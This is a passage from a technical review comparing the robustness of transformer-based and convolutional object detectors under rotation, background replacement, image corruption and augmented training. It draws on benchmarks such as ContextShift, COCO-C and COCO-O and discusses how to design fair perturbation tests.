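There were good reasons to expect transformers to be either clearly more robust or clearly less robust than convolutional detectors. Attention may let a detector make up for a hidden part of an object with evidence from the rest of the image, which is how Zou and colleagues explain DETR's results on partly masked photographs. But attention can also spread the effects of a disturbance across the image, and it makes it easier for a detector to rely on the background. A transformer also has to learn from data what is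 built into convolution, such as that an object looks the same wherever it appears.

A small test by Zou and colleagues is consistent with both arguments. They took 128 COCO photographs and added stickers designed to mislead detectors. In one photograph, DETR labelled the sticker a person with 96% confidence. Stickers that touched no object left the other detections unchanged, while those that overlapped an object sometimes made DETR less accurate on other objects too. With the stickers added, DETR's mAP was 0.512, between YOLOv5 (0.548) and Faster R-CNN (0.495). They report no scores for the same photographs without stickers, so this order may only reflect how accurate the detectors were to begin with.

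### Five detectors on the same altered photographs

ContextShift allows a more direct comparison. The table shows each detector's rAUC, with the three DETR-style detectors first. The rotation, shrinking and shift columns cover only the altered objects.

| Detector | Rotation | Shrinking | Shift | Noise background | Natural background, one object | Natural background, several objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
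| Deformable DETR | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| D-FINE | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| RF-DETR | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| YOLO26M | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Under rotation, the best detector is DETR-style, and the second-best and worst are both convolutional. Detectors within each family differ by about 0.1, while the family averages differ by only 0.02, which could come from the randomness of training alone.

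On natural backgrounds with a single object, both convolutional detectors do better than all three DETR-style ones, as one would expect if global attention made detectors depend more on context. However, Faster R-CNN loses this advantage when the other labelled objects stay in the picture, and on noise backgrounds it does worse than D-FINE and RF-DETR. YOLO26M has the highest rAUC in four of the six columns, but convolution alone cannot explain its lead, since Faster R-CNN is also convolutional and doesn't share it.

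The most closely matched pair is Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, which both use a ResNet-50 backbone. Deformable DETR has a slightly higher rAUC for rotation and shifts, while Faster R-CNN's is clearly higher for noise and natural backgrounds. Even these two trained for different lengths of time and on different kinds of altered images.

RF-DETR's backbone, the transformer DINOv2, is the most heavily pretrained of the five, yet RF-DETR has the lowest rAUC for shrinking and for single objects on natural backgrounds. Because rAUC is a ratio, RF-DETR may still be the most accurate detector on some of the altered images.

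### Why the rise in missed detections gives a different ranking

Deformable DETR's missed detections increased by 62% under rotation, compared with 84% to 147% for the other four detectors. It looks like the most robust detector by this measure, but its rAUC is the second lowest.

Percentage increases in misses are hard to compare between detectors, partly because the detectors start from different miss rates. In the background tests, Deformable DETR already missed so many of the original objects that its misses could have risen by at most 82%, compared with 270% for Faster R-CNN. Percentage increases can also rank detectors differently from the number of objects lost. On noise backgrounds, misses rose by 37% for D-FINE and 24% for Deformable DETR, although D-FINE lost about 12 objects in 100 and Deformable DETR about 13.

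The fixed confidence threshold of 0.25 adds to the problem, because the number of new misses depends on how a detector scales its scores. Suppose two detectors return identical boxes, but the second gives every box half the score. Their APs are equal. If a rotation halves all the scores, an object that the first detector scored at 0.8 drops to 0.4 and still counts as found. The second detector's score for it drops from 0.4 to 0.2, so it counts as a new miss. An object that the first detector scored at 0.4 becomes a new miss only for the first detector, because the second had already missed it in the original photograph.

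For a fairer comparison, the tester would choose a separate threshold for each detector so that all of them make the same number of false detections per original photograph. The tester would then keep those thresholds for the altered photographs and report the percentage of objects each detector loses.

### Noise, blur and weather

Researchers have compared transformer and convolutional detectors more often on corrupted images than on rotated objects or new backgrounds. The usual test set is COCO-C, which *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* introduced in 2019. It applies 15 artificial corruptions, each at five strengths, to COCO's validation photographs. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Most of them affect the whole image but leave every object in its usual place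 and surroundings, unlike a rotation or a new background.

Zou and colleagues tested YOLOv5m and two versions of DETR on these corruptions. Both DETR versions were more accurate than YOLOv5m on the original photographs but generally scored lower on the corrupted ones. The gap was largest for impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values.

They blame DETR's activation function, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and passes positive ones on unchanged, however large. This is possible, but they did not test it. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet backbone also uses ReLU, so including it in the comparison would have helped test this explanation. YOLO detectors train on much more heavily altered images than DETR does, which could explain the gap even if architecture plays no part.

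In DETR's attention map for a clean photograph, a cell on a cat attended to the rest of the cat. As impulse noise increased, the cell's attention shrank to the cells right next to it, and the maps don't show a disturbance spreading. In this example, the noise seems to have kept DETR from using the wider evidence that attention is supposed to provide.

A much larger comparison separates the effect of the backbone from that of the rest of the detector. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers 61 detectors and 25 corruptions, including the 15 from COCO-C and ten that account for scene depth, such as fog that hides distant objects more than near ones. Its main score is a detector's lowest mAP on any corruption at the middle strength. All the detectors score very low on this measure, mainly because they fail almost completely on depth-based fog and motion blur, but the paper reports the same trends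 for average scores.

Detectors with transformer backbones did clearly better on corrupted images than those with convolutional backbones, except that ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional backbone, did about as well. The DETR-style design itself did not help. The DETR successors DINO, DDQ-DETR and Co-DETR did very poorly on corrupted images with a ResNet-50 backbone. Detectors with object queries had the highest scores on clean images, but on corrupted ones they beat other designs only in a few cases, when they had a large Swin transformer backbone.

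These comparisons use existing models, so part of the transformer backbones' lead may come from their size or pretraining. Detectors that score higher on clean images also tend to score higher on corrupted ones, which makes it harder to tell robustness from general accuracy.

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about warning users when an image is too damaged to trust, but it also includes a more recent comparison of how detectors' mAP falls as corruption increases. The researchers assigned each COCO validation photograph one type of corruption and applied it at five strengths. They tested RT-DETR-l, YOLOv9-m, YOLOv10-m and YOLOv11-m, all at an input size of 640 pixels, and mAP fell in a similar way for all four.

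The similarity is less surprising because current real-time detectors increasingly combine convolution and attention. RT-DETR has a convolutional backbone and a single self-attention layer in its encoder. YOLOv10 and YOLOv11 contain attention blocks, and YOLOv10 also trains partly with one-to-one matching, much as DETR does. Of the four, only YOLOv9 is convolutional throughout.

### Paintings, tattoos and effective robustness

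COCO-C contains digitally corrupted versions of ordinary photographs. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead contains 6,782 unusual images collected from the internet, with 26,624 objects labelled using COCO's 80 classes. The images fall into six groups: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects such as origami and toys, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Many change the objects as well as the surroundings, so COCO-O measures how well a detector handles unfamiliar images in general and cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

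More accurate detectors usually score higher on COCO-O as well. To separate robustness from this general trend, Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 well-known detectors. It predicts that a detector's mAP on COCO-O will be 0.45 times its mAP on COCO. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and predicted scores:

effective robustness = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO.

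DETR scores 42.0 on COCO, so the line predicts 18.9 on COCO-O. DETR actually scores 17.1, an effective robustness of −1.8. The table compares DETR with Deformable DETR and several versions of Faster R-CNN. Swin-T and PVTv2-B2 are transformer backbones.

| Detector | COCO mAP | COCO-O mAP | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | −1.82 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 18.5 | −1.49 |
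| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.41 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 19.1 | +1.37 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 42.5 | 21.1 | +1.94 |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.33 |

DETR scores higher on COCO-O than the basic Faster R-CNN, but by less than its lead on ordinary photographs would predict, so its effective robustness is lower. The COCO-O score is the better guide for choosing between these two detectors for use on cartoons or in fog, but effective robustness is more useful for studying which design copes better with unfamiliar images.

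The most informative comparison is between DETR, which has its transformer after a convolutional backbone, and Faster R-CNN with Swin-T, which has it in the backbone. The two are almost equally accurate on COCO, but Faster R-CNN with Swin-T scores 4 points higher on COCO-O. Mao and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the rest of the detector, which agrees with the later results from *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*.

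Mao and colleagues suspect that DETR's one-to-one matching and learned queries depend too heavily on the training data, but they regard the cause as unsolved. Training length could also matter, since DETR trained for 500 passes over COCO, far more than is normal for Faster R-CNN. Mao and colleagues found that longer training did not make Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet consistently more robust, and they suggest that the resulting gains on COCO may partly be overfitting. If long training raises a detector's COCO score without a matching rise on COCO-O, its effective robustness falls, whatever its architecture. Carion and colleagues' strengthened Faster R-CNN would be a good test of this, because it also trained for longer than usual and scores 42.0 on COCO.

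Pretraining can have a larger effect on robustness than the choice between DETR and Faster R-CNN. With the same detector and ResNet-50 backbone, effective robustness ranged from −1.9 to +1.2 depending on the backbone's pretraining method and data. This 3.1-point range is more than twice the 1.4-point gap between DETR and the basic Faster R-CNN.

Mao and colleagues also tested 53 of the strongest detectors available at the time. A detector based on EVA, a vision model with about a billion parameters and very large-scale pretraining, scored highest on COCO-O. The best detector trained only on COCO and the standard ImageNet set had an effective robustness of 7.9 and did not make the top ten. Mao and colleagues warn that the large models may have seen cartoons, sketches and similar images during pretraining. If so, COCO-O is a weaker test of performance on unfamiliar images for them than for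 DETR.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also ran their five detectors on COCO-O, where each lost between 49.6% and 50.8% of its mAP. The rise in missed detections on natural backgrounds with several objects varied much more between detectors, and they argue from this contrast that ContextShift distinguishes better between them. However, some of that variation comes from the detectors' different starting points, and by rAUC only YOLO26M stands out on the same test.

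The two sets of COCO-O results also don't match exactly. Deformable DETR lost 58% in the test by Mao and colleagues. The two teams probably used different settings or a different version of mAP, so effective robustness calculated from one set of results should not be compared with effective robustness calculated from the other.

### A comparison that changes only the backbone

Jeeveswaran, Kathiresan and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Vision Transformers on Dense Prediction Tasks*, kept most of these other factors fixed. They built six detectors with the same FCOS prediction head, which makes dense predictions without object queries. Three had a DeiT transformer backbone, and three had a convolutional backbone with roughly as many parameters. All six started from ImageNet weights and trained on COCO for 55 epochs with the same optimiser, data augmentation and input size (512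 by 512 pixels).

The table shows their mAP on clean photographs and the average over 15 corruptions, calculated from the scores for each corruption.

| Backbone | Type | Clean mAP | Mean corrupted mAP | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 26.0 | 14.4 | 55% |
| DeiT-T | transformer | 38.2 | 26.1 | 68% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 39.5 | 21.9 | 55% |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 42.6 | 30.6 | 72% |
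| ResNeXt-101 | convolutional | 41.2 | 24.6 | 60% |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 45.9 | 33.8 | 74% |

The transformer in each pair is also more accurate on clean images, but this can't explain its whole advantage. The detector with DeiT-T, the smallest of the six, is less accurate than those with ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 on clean images but more accurate than both on corrupted ones.

The transformer's advantage varies with the type of damage. Under impulse noise, the detector with DeiT-S kept 73% of its clean mAP and the one with ResNet-50 kept 50%. Under zoom blur, they kept only 21% and 17%. DETR, by contrast, is weak against impulse noise. It puts its transformer after a convolutional backbone, so the noise passes through the convolutions first.

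Input size can change the ranking. When Jeeveswaran and colleagues tested the trained detectors on larger images, of up to 960 pixels, without retraining them, accuracy fell for both types. It fell faster for the transformers, and the convolutional detectors did better at high resolutions. A transformer has to stretch its learned position encodings to cover a larger grid, and Jeeveswaran and colleagues think this works less well for detection than for labelling individual pixels.

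Even in this study, some of DeiT's lead may come from how it was trained. All the backbones began with weights trained on ImageNet, but DeiT's usual training recipe is more elaborate than the standard one for ResNet. In the COCO-O tests, a better ImageNet recipe for the same ResNet-50 raised Faster R-CNN's effective robustness from −0.41 to +0.59.

The experiment also does not test DETR's decoder, because none of the six detectors has one, and its corruptions do not include rotated objects or replaced backgrounds. RF-DETR's unremarkable results in ContextShift suggest that a transformer backbone may help much less with those changes, but RF-DETR differs from the other four detectors tested there in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

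### What a fair comparison needs

A direct test would require training four detectors, one for each combination of backbone (convolutional or transformer) and head (dense prediction or DETR-style decoder). Comparing detectors that differ only in backbone or only in head would isolate the effect of each. The four results would also show whether the decoder helps only with a transformer backbone, a possibility raised by the results for large Swin models.

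All four detectors would need the same pretraining data and recipe, the same data augmentation and the same input size. Training length is harder to equalise, since the original DETR learns much more slowly than a dense detector. Using a faster-learning successor such as Deformable DETR would reduce this problem. The tester could also save each detector at several points during training and compare versions with equal AP on clean photographs, which would also control for clean accuracy.

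With three random starts for each combination, this would take 12 training runs. The tester could then run the detectors on ContextShift's published images and on COCO-C, and compare their results object by object. ContextShift's existing results come from released models without a common input size. They are useful for choosing among those five detectors, but they can't show how much of any difference comes from attention.

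## Does training on altered images remove the weakness?

Training on altered images reduces some of these weaknesses but doesn't remove them. When Zlotnikov and colleagues added rotated objects to YOLO26M's training images, the model's loss under rotation fell by more than half. Training on other kinds of altered images helped much less with rotation. The loss on new backgrounds hardly changed, even when the training images included new backgrounds.

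### New images need new labels

Using altered images in training is called augmentation. The software usually makes a new random change each time a photograph is used, so over 50 passes through the data the detector trains on 50 different versions of each photograph. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) divides the common changes into photometric ones, such as blur, noise and altered brightness, and geometric ones, such as rotation, flipping, shifting and scaling.

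Geometric changes to a training image require updated box coordinates, as they do in a perturbation test. In a photograph 640 pixels wide, a left-to-right flip moves a dog's box from columns 100–300 to columns 340–540. If the software kept the old box, the detector would be trained to draw a box where there is no dog.

Some methods combine several photographs. Mosaic, described in *Class Imbalance in Object Detection* (2024), crops four training images, stitches them into one, and adjusts their bounding boxes to match. Mixing images weakens the link between objects and their usual backgrounds.

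Software can compute exact new labels for flipped images and mosaics, but for rotated images it also needs each object's outline. Training on rotated images with poor labels can be worse than not using rotated images at all. Kalra and colleagues compared three ways of training on four datasets. The table shows AP on ordinary, upright test images.

| Dataset | No rotation | Rotation, oversized labels | Rotation, better labels |
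|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 51.9 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Transparent objects in bins | 48.5 | 37.5 | 50.4 |
| Synthetic fruit | 84.3 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| Oxford Pets | 80.7 | 79.5 | 81.3 |

Training with the oversized labels from the largest-box method lowered AP on all four datasets, while training with better labels raised it. On the transparent objects, the oversized labels barely changed AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (79.1), but AP at 0.75 fell from 54.3 to 28.5. The detector still found the objects but had learned to draw loose boxes around them. With better labels, AP at 0.75 was 56.8.

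The last column combines the ellipse method for estimating the new box with a training rule that allows for errors in the estimate. Under this rule, training does not adjust a predicted box if its overlap with the label (IoU) is high enough. The required IoU depends on the angle. In the version that worked best on COCO, it is 0.87 for an image turned by 5 degrees and 0.5 for one turned by 10 degrees. On upright COCO images, the ellipse labels raised AP from 35.2 to 38.2, and adding the rule raised it to 39.3.

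### What current detectors train on

Carion and colleagues randomly resized DETR's training images and cropped half of them to a random rectangle. The crops were meant to help the encoder learn relationships across the whole image, and they raised AP on ordinary COCO images by about 1 point.

Later detectors use very different recipes.

| Detector | Main changes in training |
|---|---|
| D-FINE | colour distortion, zooming out, crops, varying input size |
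| RF-DETR | left-to-right flips, crops |
| DEIMv2 | mosaic, MixUp, Copy-Blend |
| YOLO26 | mosaic, MixUp, copy-paste, scaling |
| YOLO-NB-M | mosaic, MixUp, copy-paste, colour changes, scaling, shifts, flips, random erasing |

MixUp blends two whole photographs. Copy-paste cuts objects out of one photograph and places them in another, and Copy-Blend also blends them with the image underneath. YOLO-NB-M is a YOLO-type detector from *Numbat* (2026), which copies an existing implementation's recipe and lists it in full.

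None of these descriptions mentions rotating the training images. Developers may avoid it partly because the usual software produces the oversized labels that Kalra and colleagues found harmful. Robinson and colleagues give a different reason for leaving top-to-bottom flips out of RF-DETR's training. They say a self-driving car's person detector trained on upside-down people might report reflections in puddles as people. They argue that every augmentation assumes something about the images a detector will be used on, and RF-DETR has to suit many kinds of images.

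In *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2025) heavily mix DEIMv2's training images, using mosaic, MixUp and Copy-Blend, to put more objects into each image. This has little to do with robustness. DETR-style training pairs each labelled object with a single query, so a photograph with two objects provides only two positive examples. Jocher and colleagues use stronger scaling, MixUp and copy-paste for the larger versions of YOLO26 to guard against overfitting.

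Many recipes also turn off some augmentation near the end of training. YOLO-NB-M trains without mosaic for its last ten passes, and the large D-FINE drops its stronger changes for the last 2 of 74 passes. *Affinity and Diversity* (2020) found that turning augmentation off can raise image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test images. One suggested explanation is that the network recovers from the mismatch between altered and ordinary images. For a detector that has to handle altered images, this recovery could undo part of the benefit of augmentation, but none of these studies tested that possibility.

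### Retraining YOLO26M

ContextShift includes the most direct test of whether training on altered images removes the weakness. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M nine times, for 40 passes each. The baseline used only COCO's 118,000 training images. Each of the other eight versions added about 11,000 images with one kind of change: rotation, shifting, shrinking, enlargement, a natural background, or one of three artificial backgrounds. The experiment included no DETR-style detector.

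The first test used 990 unaltered COCO validation images. Training with the geometric changes and natural backgrounds raised AP from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.903. Missed detections fell by 8.9% to 21.1%, and the number of accepted boxes rose by 22% to 36%. Training with artificial backgrounds worked about as well, and training with noise gave the highest AP, 0.904.

Zlotnikov and colleagues do not report how many false detections the retrained detectors made, although the rise in accepted boxes makes that number important. AP in these results seems to be the share of objects found, with one scored object per image. If so, the baseline accepted at least 0.877 boxes per image. With shrunken objects in training, the number of boxes rose by 22.3%, or at least 0.20 per image, but the detector found only 0.026 more scored objects per image. For all eight versions, the additional boxes outnumber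 the newly found objects by at least seven to one.

Some of the additional boxes may correctly mark other objects in the photographs, and some are probably false. Lowering the confidence threshold would also reduce misses and add boxes, so a fair comparison would hold the number of false detections per image constant.

The gains are also small in absolute terms, between 11 and 27 additional objects found on 990 images. Suppose the version trained on enlarged objects found 30 objects that the baseline missed and missed 19 that the baseline found. The 95% confidence interval for its gain of 1.1 points would then run from −0.3 to 2.5. All eight versions did better than the baseline, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they were all compared with the same baseline, which was trained only once. If that training run happened to score low, all eight gains are overstated.

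The baseline also trained on about 9% fewer images per pass. Zlotnikov and colleagues argue that merely repeating photographs would not help, so the gains must come from the alterations. However, their paper is inconsistent about the source of the altered images. The appendix describes the source as COCO's training photographs, but the checklist mentions 3,961 validation photographs for "training composites". If the checklist is right, the eight versions also trained on photographs that were not in the baseline's training set, which could improve a detector even without alterations. Adding the same source photographs, unaltered, to the baseline's training set would show whether the gains come from the alterations.

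### The form of the training occluder

How much training on altered images helps with partly hidden objects depends heavily on the kind of alteration. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained Faster R-CNN on three versions of photographs of unobstructed vehicles: unchanged, with blank patches over parts of the image (CutOut), and with objects from other photographs pasted over the vehicles. They tested it on COCO photographs in which real objects hid part of the vehicle. The table shows AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

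| Detector and training | Not hidden | Lightly hidden | Moderately hidden | Heavily hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, unchanged images | 77.2 | 59.0 | 40.8 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, blank patches | 80.7 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 33.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, pasted objects | 82.5 | 66.0 | 50.7 | 45.6 |
| CompositionalNet, unchanged images | 86.8 | 77.8 | 65.4 | 59.6 |

Training with the blank patches raised AP on heavily hidden vehicles by 8.7 points, while training with the pasted objects raised it by 21.0. On lightly hidden vehicles, the gains were closer, at 4.3 and 7.0. A blank patch looks little like another object, but a pasted object has its own outline and texture, so the detector has to learn which visible parts belong to the vehicle.

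CompositionalNet did best, although its training included no occluded images. It recognises a vehicle from the arrangement of its parts, estimates where they are covered, and gives those areas little weight. The version in the table also limits the influence of the surroundings. Its lead of 14 points over the best-trained Faster R-CNN suggests that augmentation left much of the problem unsolved.

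That lead may be smaller for a modern detector, because Faster R-CNN used VGG-16, an old convolutional backbone. In the same paper's tests of image classifiers, VGG-16 still performed poorly under strong occlusion after training on occluded images, while the newer ResNeXt became much more robust. The test included no DETR-style detector and covered only vehicles.

Some current training recipes include copy-paste augmentation, which also covers parts of objects with other objects. Detectors trained with it may therefore already have some of the benefit that pasted occluders gave Faster R-CNN.

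### Do the gains carry over to other changes?

In the occlusion experiment, the gains from training on artificial occluders carried over to real ones, and more so when the artificial ones were realistic. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested each retrained version of YOLO26M on several kinds of change, so we can check more broadly whether gains carry over. The table shows rAUC for the three changes that caused clear losses.

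| Test | Baseline | Trained on the same change | Trained on another change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.594 | 0.823 | 0.598 to 0.655 |
| Shrinking | 0.815 | 0.935 | 0.822 to 0.849 |
| New natural background | 0.346 | 0.385 | 0.348 to 0.358 |

Every version did at least slightly better than the baseline on all three tests. But training on a different change from the one tested gave at most about 30% of the gain from training on the same one. The largest such gain was on rotated objects, for the version trained on shifted objects. Both changes involve cutting out the object and repairing the hole in the background, so this version may have learned to handle the editing as well as the new position.

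Training on images altered in the same way recovered 56% of the performance the baseline lost under rotation and 65% under shrinking, but only 6% on new backgrounds. One possible reason is that the rotation test used the same four angles as the training images, while the background test used scenes that were not in training. Backgrounds can vary far more than quarter turns, and 11,000 examples may be too few to learn from.

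Zlotnikov and colleagues are more optimistic about backgrounds. They report that training on new backgrounds raised the average rAUC on the other changes by 11.3 points, the best result of any version. However, they compare an average over four tests with a baseline average over five. The fifth is the background test, in which the baseline scored only 0.346. On the same four tests, the baseline averages 0.872 and the version trained on new backgrounds 0.880, a gain of less than 1 point. With the same correction, results for the four versions trained on geometric changes range from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.4.

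These averages may slightly understate the benefit. They include enlargement, on which every retrained version had a lower rAUC than the baseline, probably because the retrained versions scored higher on unaltered images.

*Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024) trained a detector on clear-weather images and tested it in both clear weather and rain. Adding left-to-right flips improved the detector, although flips have nothing to do with rain, and a richer set of altered images improved it further. These results suggest that a more varied training set can help generally.

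Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *PhysAug* that the usual mix of visual changes has limited value for unfamiliar conditions because it ignores how real images degrade. Their method simulates how particles in the air affect light. Like most work on unfamiliar conditions, it deals with the look of the image, and it does not address objects in unusual positions or poses.

Studies of image classifiers disagree on whether training on one kind of image damage helps with others. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) describes a 2018 experiment in which training on one of 12 kinds did not tend to help with the rest, and a 2020 experiment in which training on random noise helped with many kinds. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) suggests that the benefit depends on how similarly the network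 represents the training and test changes, which could explain the different results. The detector results fit this explanation, since pasted occluders resemble real ones more than blank patches do.

The benefit can shrink even when a detector is trained and tested on the same kind of change. In the rotation tests by Kalra and colleagues, accuracy still fell at angles larger than most of those in training.

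### When the test is part of the training recipe

A tester who rotates objects to four angles usually means them to represent a much larger set of unfamiliar views, such as an overturned car or a chair on its side. If the developer trains the detector on the same four angles, its score can rise without any improvement on the other views. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* makes the same point about image damage: developers who know which kinds are in the test can add them to the training images. Some researchers therefore exclude the test changes from training.

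Zlotnikov and colleagues kept the test photographs and background scenes separate from those used in training, so the retrained detectors could not have memorised them. But they made the training images with the same four angles, the same LaMa software to fill the holes and apparently the same levels of shrinking as the test images. A detector could learn to treat traces of the editing as a sign that an object is nearby, which would raise its score on ContextShift but would not help it detect a real overturned car in an unedited photograph.

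The overlap also affects comparisons between released detectors. The recipe in *Numbat* scales images by up to 90% and shifts them by up to 10%, while ContextShift shrinks objects by 10% to 75% and shifts them by 5% to 40%. Mosaic and copy-paste also place objects in unfamiliar surroundings. This could help explain why YOLO26M, whose recipe includes both, did well on shifts and natural backgrounds, and why RF-DETR, with only flips and crops, did not. But the five detectors differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot establish the cause. RF-DETR also trains at varying resolutions, so its training includes objects at different sizes.

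A test that overlaps with training can still check a specific requirement. If a warehouse camera will see boxes lying on any side, the developer should train on rotated boxes and then test on new photographs of rotated boxes. To check whether a detector has learned something more general, the tester needs changes that were absent from training. If the detector was trained on rotations of 45, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the tester could start with 20, 70 and 135 degrees and use different software to fill the holes. A harder test would leave rotation out of training or use real photographs of fallen objects.

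## What do these tests miss, and when do they mislead?

A perturbation test can falsely indicate a weakness when the detector reacts to traces of the editing. It can also miss a real weakness that none of its images trigger. Control images protect against the first error but not the second.

### Traces of the editing

A dog cut out of a COCO image often carries a thin fringe of lawn, because COCO's outlines are not exact. The cutout's edge may be sharper than the edges in an ordinary photograph, and the patch that fills the hole may be smoother than the grass around it. Resizing the dog, or rotating it by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees, requires interpolation between pixels, which blurs fine detail. A new background adds further mismatches. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists incorrect light direction,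 inconsistent shadows, mismatched colour tone, and errors in scale and perspective.

Looking through a sample of the images is not enough to rule out an effect on the detector. According to *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017), the edges of pasted objects look subtle, but detectors trained on images with such edges perform poorly.

ContextShift's rotation results help test whether some of these traces explain the loss in accuracy. Rotating an object by 90 or 180 degrees requires no interpolation, so blur from interpolation cannot explain the large loss at 90 degrees. Both rotations also need the same cutout and the same filled hole, yet accuracy partly recovers at 180 degrees. Most of that difference must therefore come from the object's orientation, although a long object leaves more of the filled patch visible after a 90-degree turn.

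In the retraining experiment, the YOLO26M trained on shifted objects also did somewhat better on rotated ones, which gives a rough idea of how much the editing matters. If it improved only because it had learned to handle the editing, the editing caused about 15% of the baseline's loss under rotation (0.061 of 0.406 in rAUC).

A model's wrong answers can also be a sign that it is reacting to the editing. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, for example, ResNet-50's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze and carton, when parts of the photographs were blanked out. A tester can check a detector for the same sign by counting its false detections by class. If "kite" becomes more common on altered photographs of dogs, buses and chairs, the detector is probably responding to the edge of the cutout. In ContextShift, false detections rose by only 6% under rotation, so the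 detectors seldom mistook the traces of editing for other objects. The traces could still have made the real objects harder to find, but counting false detections would not reveal the objects that were missed.

### What five blending settings rule out

Before placing an object on a natural background, Zlotnikov and colleagues process the cutout in four steps. They trim one pixel from its outline, soften the edge, scale its brightness by up to 15% to match the new background, and blur it slightly. To find out whether the results depend on these steps, they repeated the single-object test with five settings:

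- a raw paste
- trimming only
- trimming and softening
- the default, with all four steps
- a stronger version, which trims two pixels and allows a brightness change of 30%

Each of the five settings covered 1,079 objects on 30 backgrounds. In all of them, poorly suited backgrounds led to more missed detections and fewer boxes, and the curve kept its overall shape. The size of the loss varied, but the results appear only as curves, without numerical values.

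This rules out a single blending method, such as a hard edge, as the cause of the curve's shape. It does not show how much of the loss comes from editing in general, because an editing trace that made objects harder to find on every background would lower the whole curve without changing its shape. All five settings also share some traces, since none corrects the direction of the light, adds a shadow or adjusts the perspective.

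Stronger blending is not necessarily a cleaner test either, because it changes the object. Trimming one pixel from each side of a 20-by-20-pixel object leaves 81% of its area, and trimming two leaves 64%. If a detector misses more objects at the strongest setting, it may be because less of each object is visible.

The control that chose backgrounds by the similarity of letter sequences has the same limitation. Zlotnikov and colleagues attribute its rise in missed detections to the background swap, but each swap both changes the scene and edits the image, so the control cannot separate the two effects.

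### The missing control

A tester could measure the effect of the editing alone by cutting out the object, processing it as usual and pasting it back in the same place. ContextShift has no such control. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector finds 900 of 1,000 objects in the original photographs, 880 after they are pasted back, and 700 on new backgrounds. The editing then accounts for 20 of the 200 additional misses.

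This control would still understate the effect of editing traces on images with new backgrounds, because when the dog returns to its own lawn, the fringe of grass around it matches and the light comes from the correct direction. A second control could place the dog on a photograph of a different lawn, at a suitable size and position. The scene would still suit a dog, but the image would contain the usual traces of editing.

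Enlargement is the closest thing ContextShift has to a control for editing artifacts, because it also cuts out an object and pastes it over a repaired background. All five detectors had an rAUC above 1 on enlarged objects, so the cutting and pasting cannot have done much harm, unless the benefit of a larger object hid it. This makes it less likely that editing artifacts distorted the rotation results. It is less relevant to the background tests, because an enlarged object stays in its original scene, where the lighting still matches.

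Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding*, came closer to the missing control, but they edited the training images, not the test photographs. They trained separate detectors for aeroplanes, bicycles, birds, boats and bottles. In one version of the training images, they cut out every object, enlarged it by 20% to 50%, changed its colour slightly and blended it back over the original. In another, they placed all the objects on random backgrounds.

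| Training images | Mean AP over the five classes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 50.7 |
| Objects enlarged and blended back in place | 51.6 |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 33.8 |

These means are calculated from the scores for each class. The paper reports the first mean as 48.7, which does not match its five class scores. Using those scores, the gain from blending objects back is about 1 point, not 3. This does not change the main conclusion that traces of editing did no visible harm in training, while unsuitable surroundings lowered the mean by 17 points.

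This is only indirect evidence about perturbation tests. A detector can learn to tolerate traces of pasting if every training object has them, but they may be new to a detector trained on ordinary photographs. YOLO26M is an exception because its training recipe includes pasted objects.

### Failures that flat edits cannot produce

Two-dimensional edits to a photograph cannot show an object's hidden sides, change a dog's pose from lying to standing, or produce a kind of chair that is missing from the source photographs. A detector may therefore do well in the test and still fail on new viewpoints, poses and kinds of object.

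Edited images also inherit the camera settings of the original photographs. In *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) recovered these settings for nearly 60% of COCO's photographs. Almost 90% of those combined a short exposure with an ISO setting (the camera's sensitivity to light) of 800 or less. Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, YOLOv3 and RetinaNet performed about as expected in this range, but their mAP fluctuated widely outside it. Some of the fluctuation may be chance, because the rarer settings had few images and different objects. Still, a test based on COCO provides little evidence of how well a detector would work with a camera used at night.

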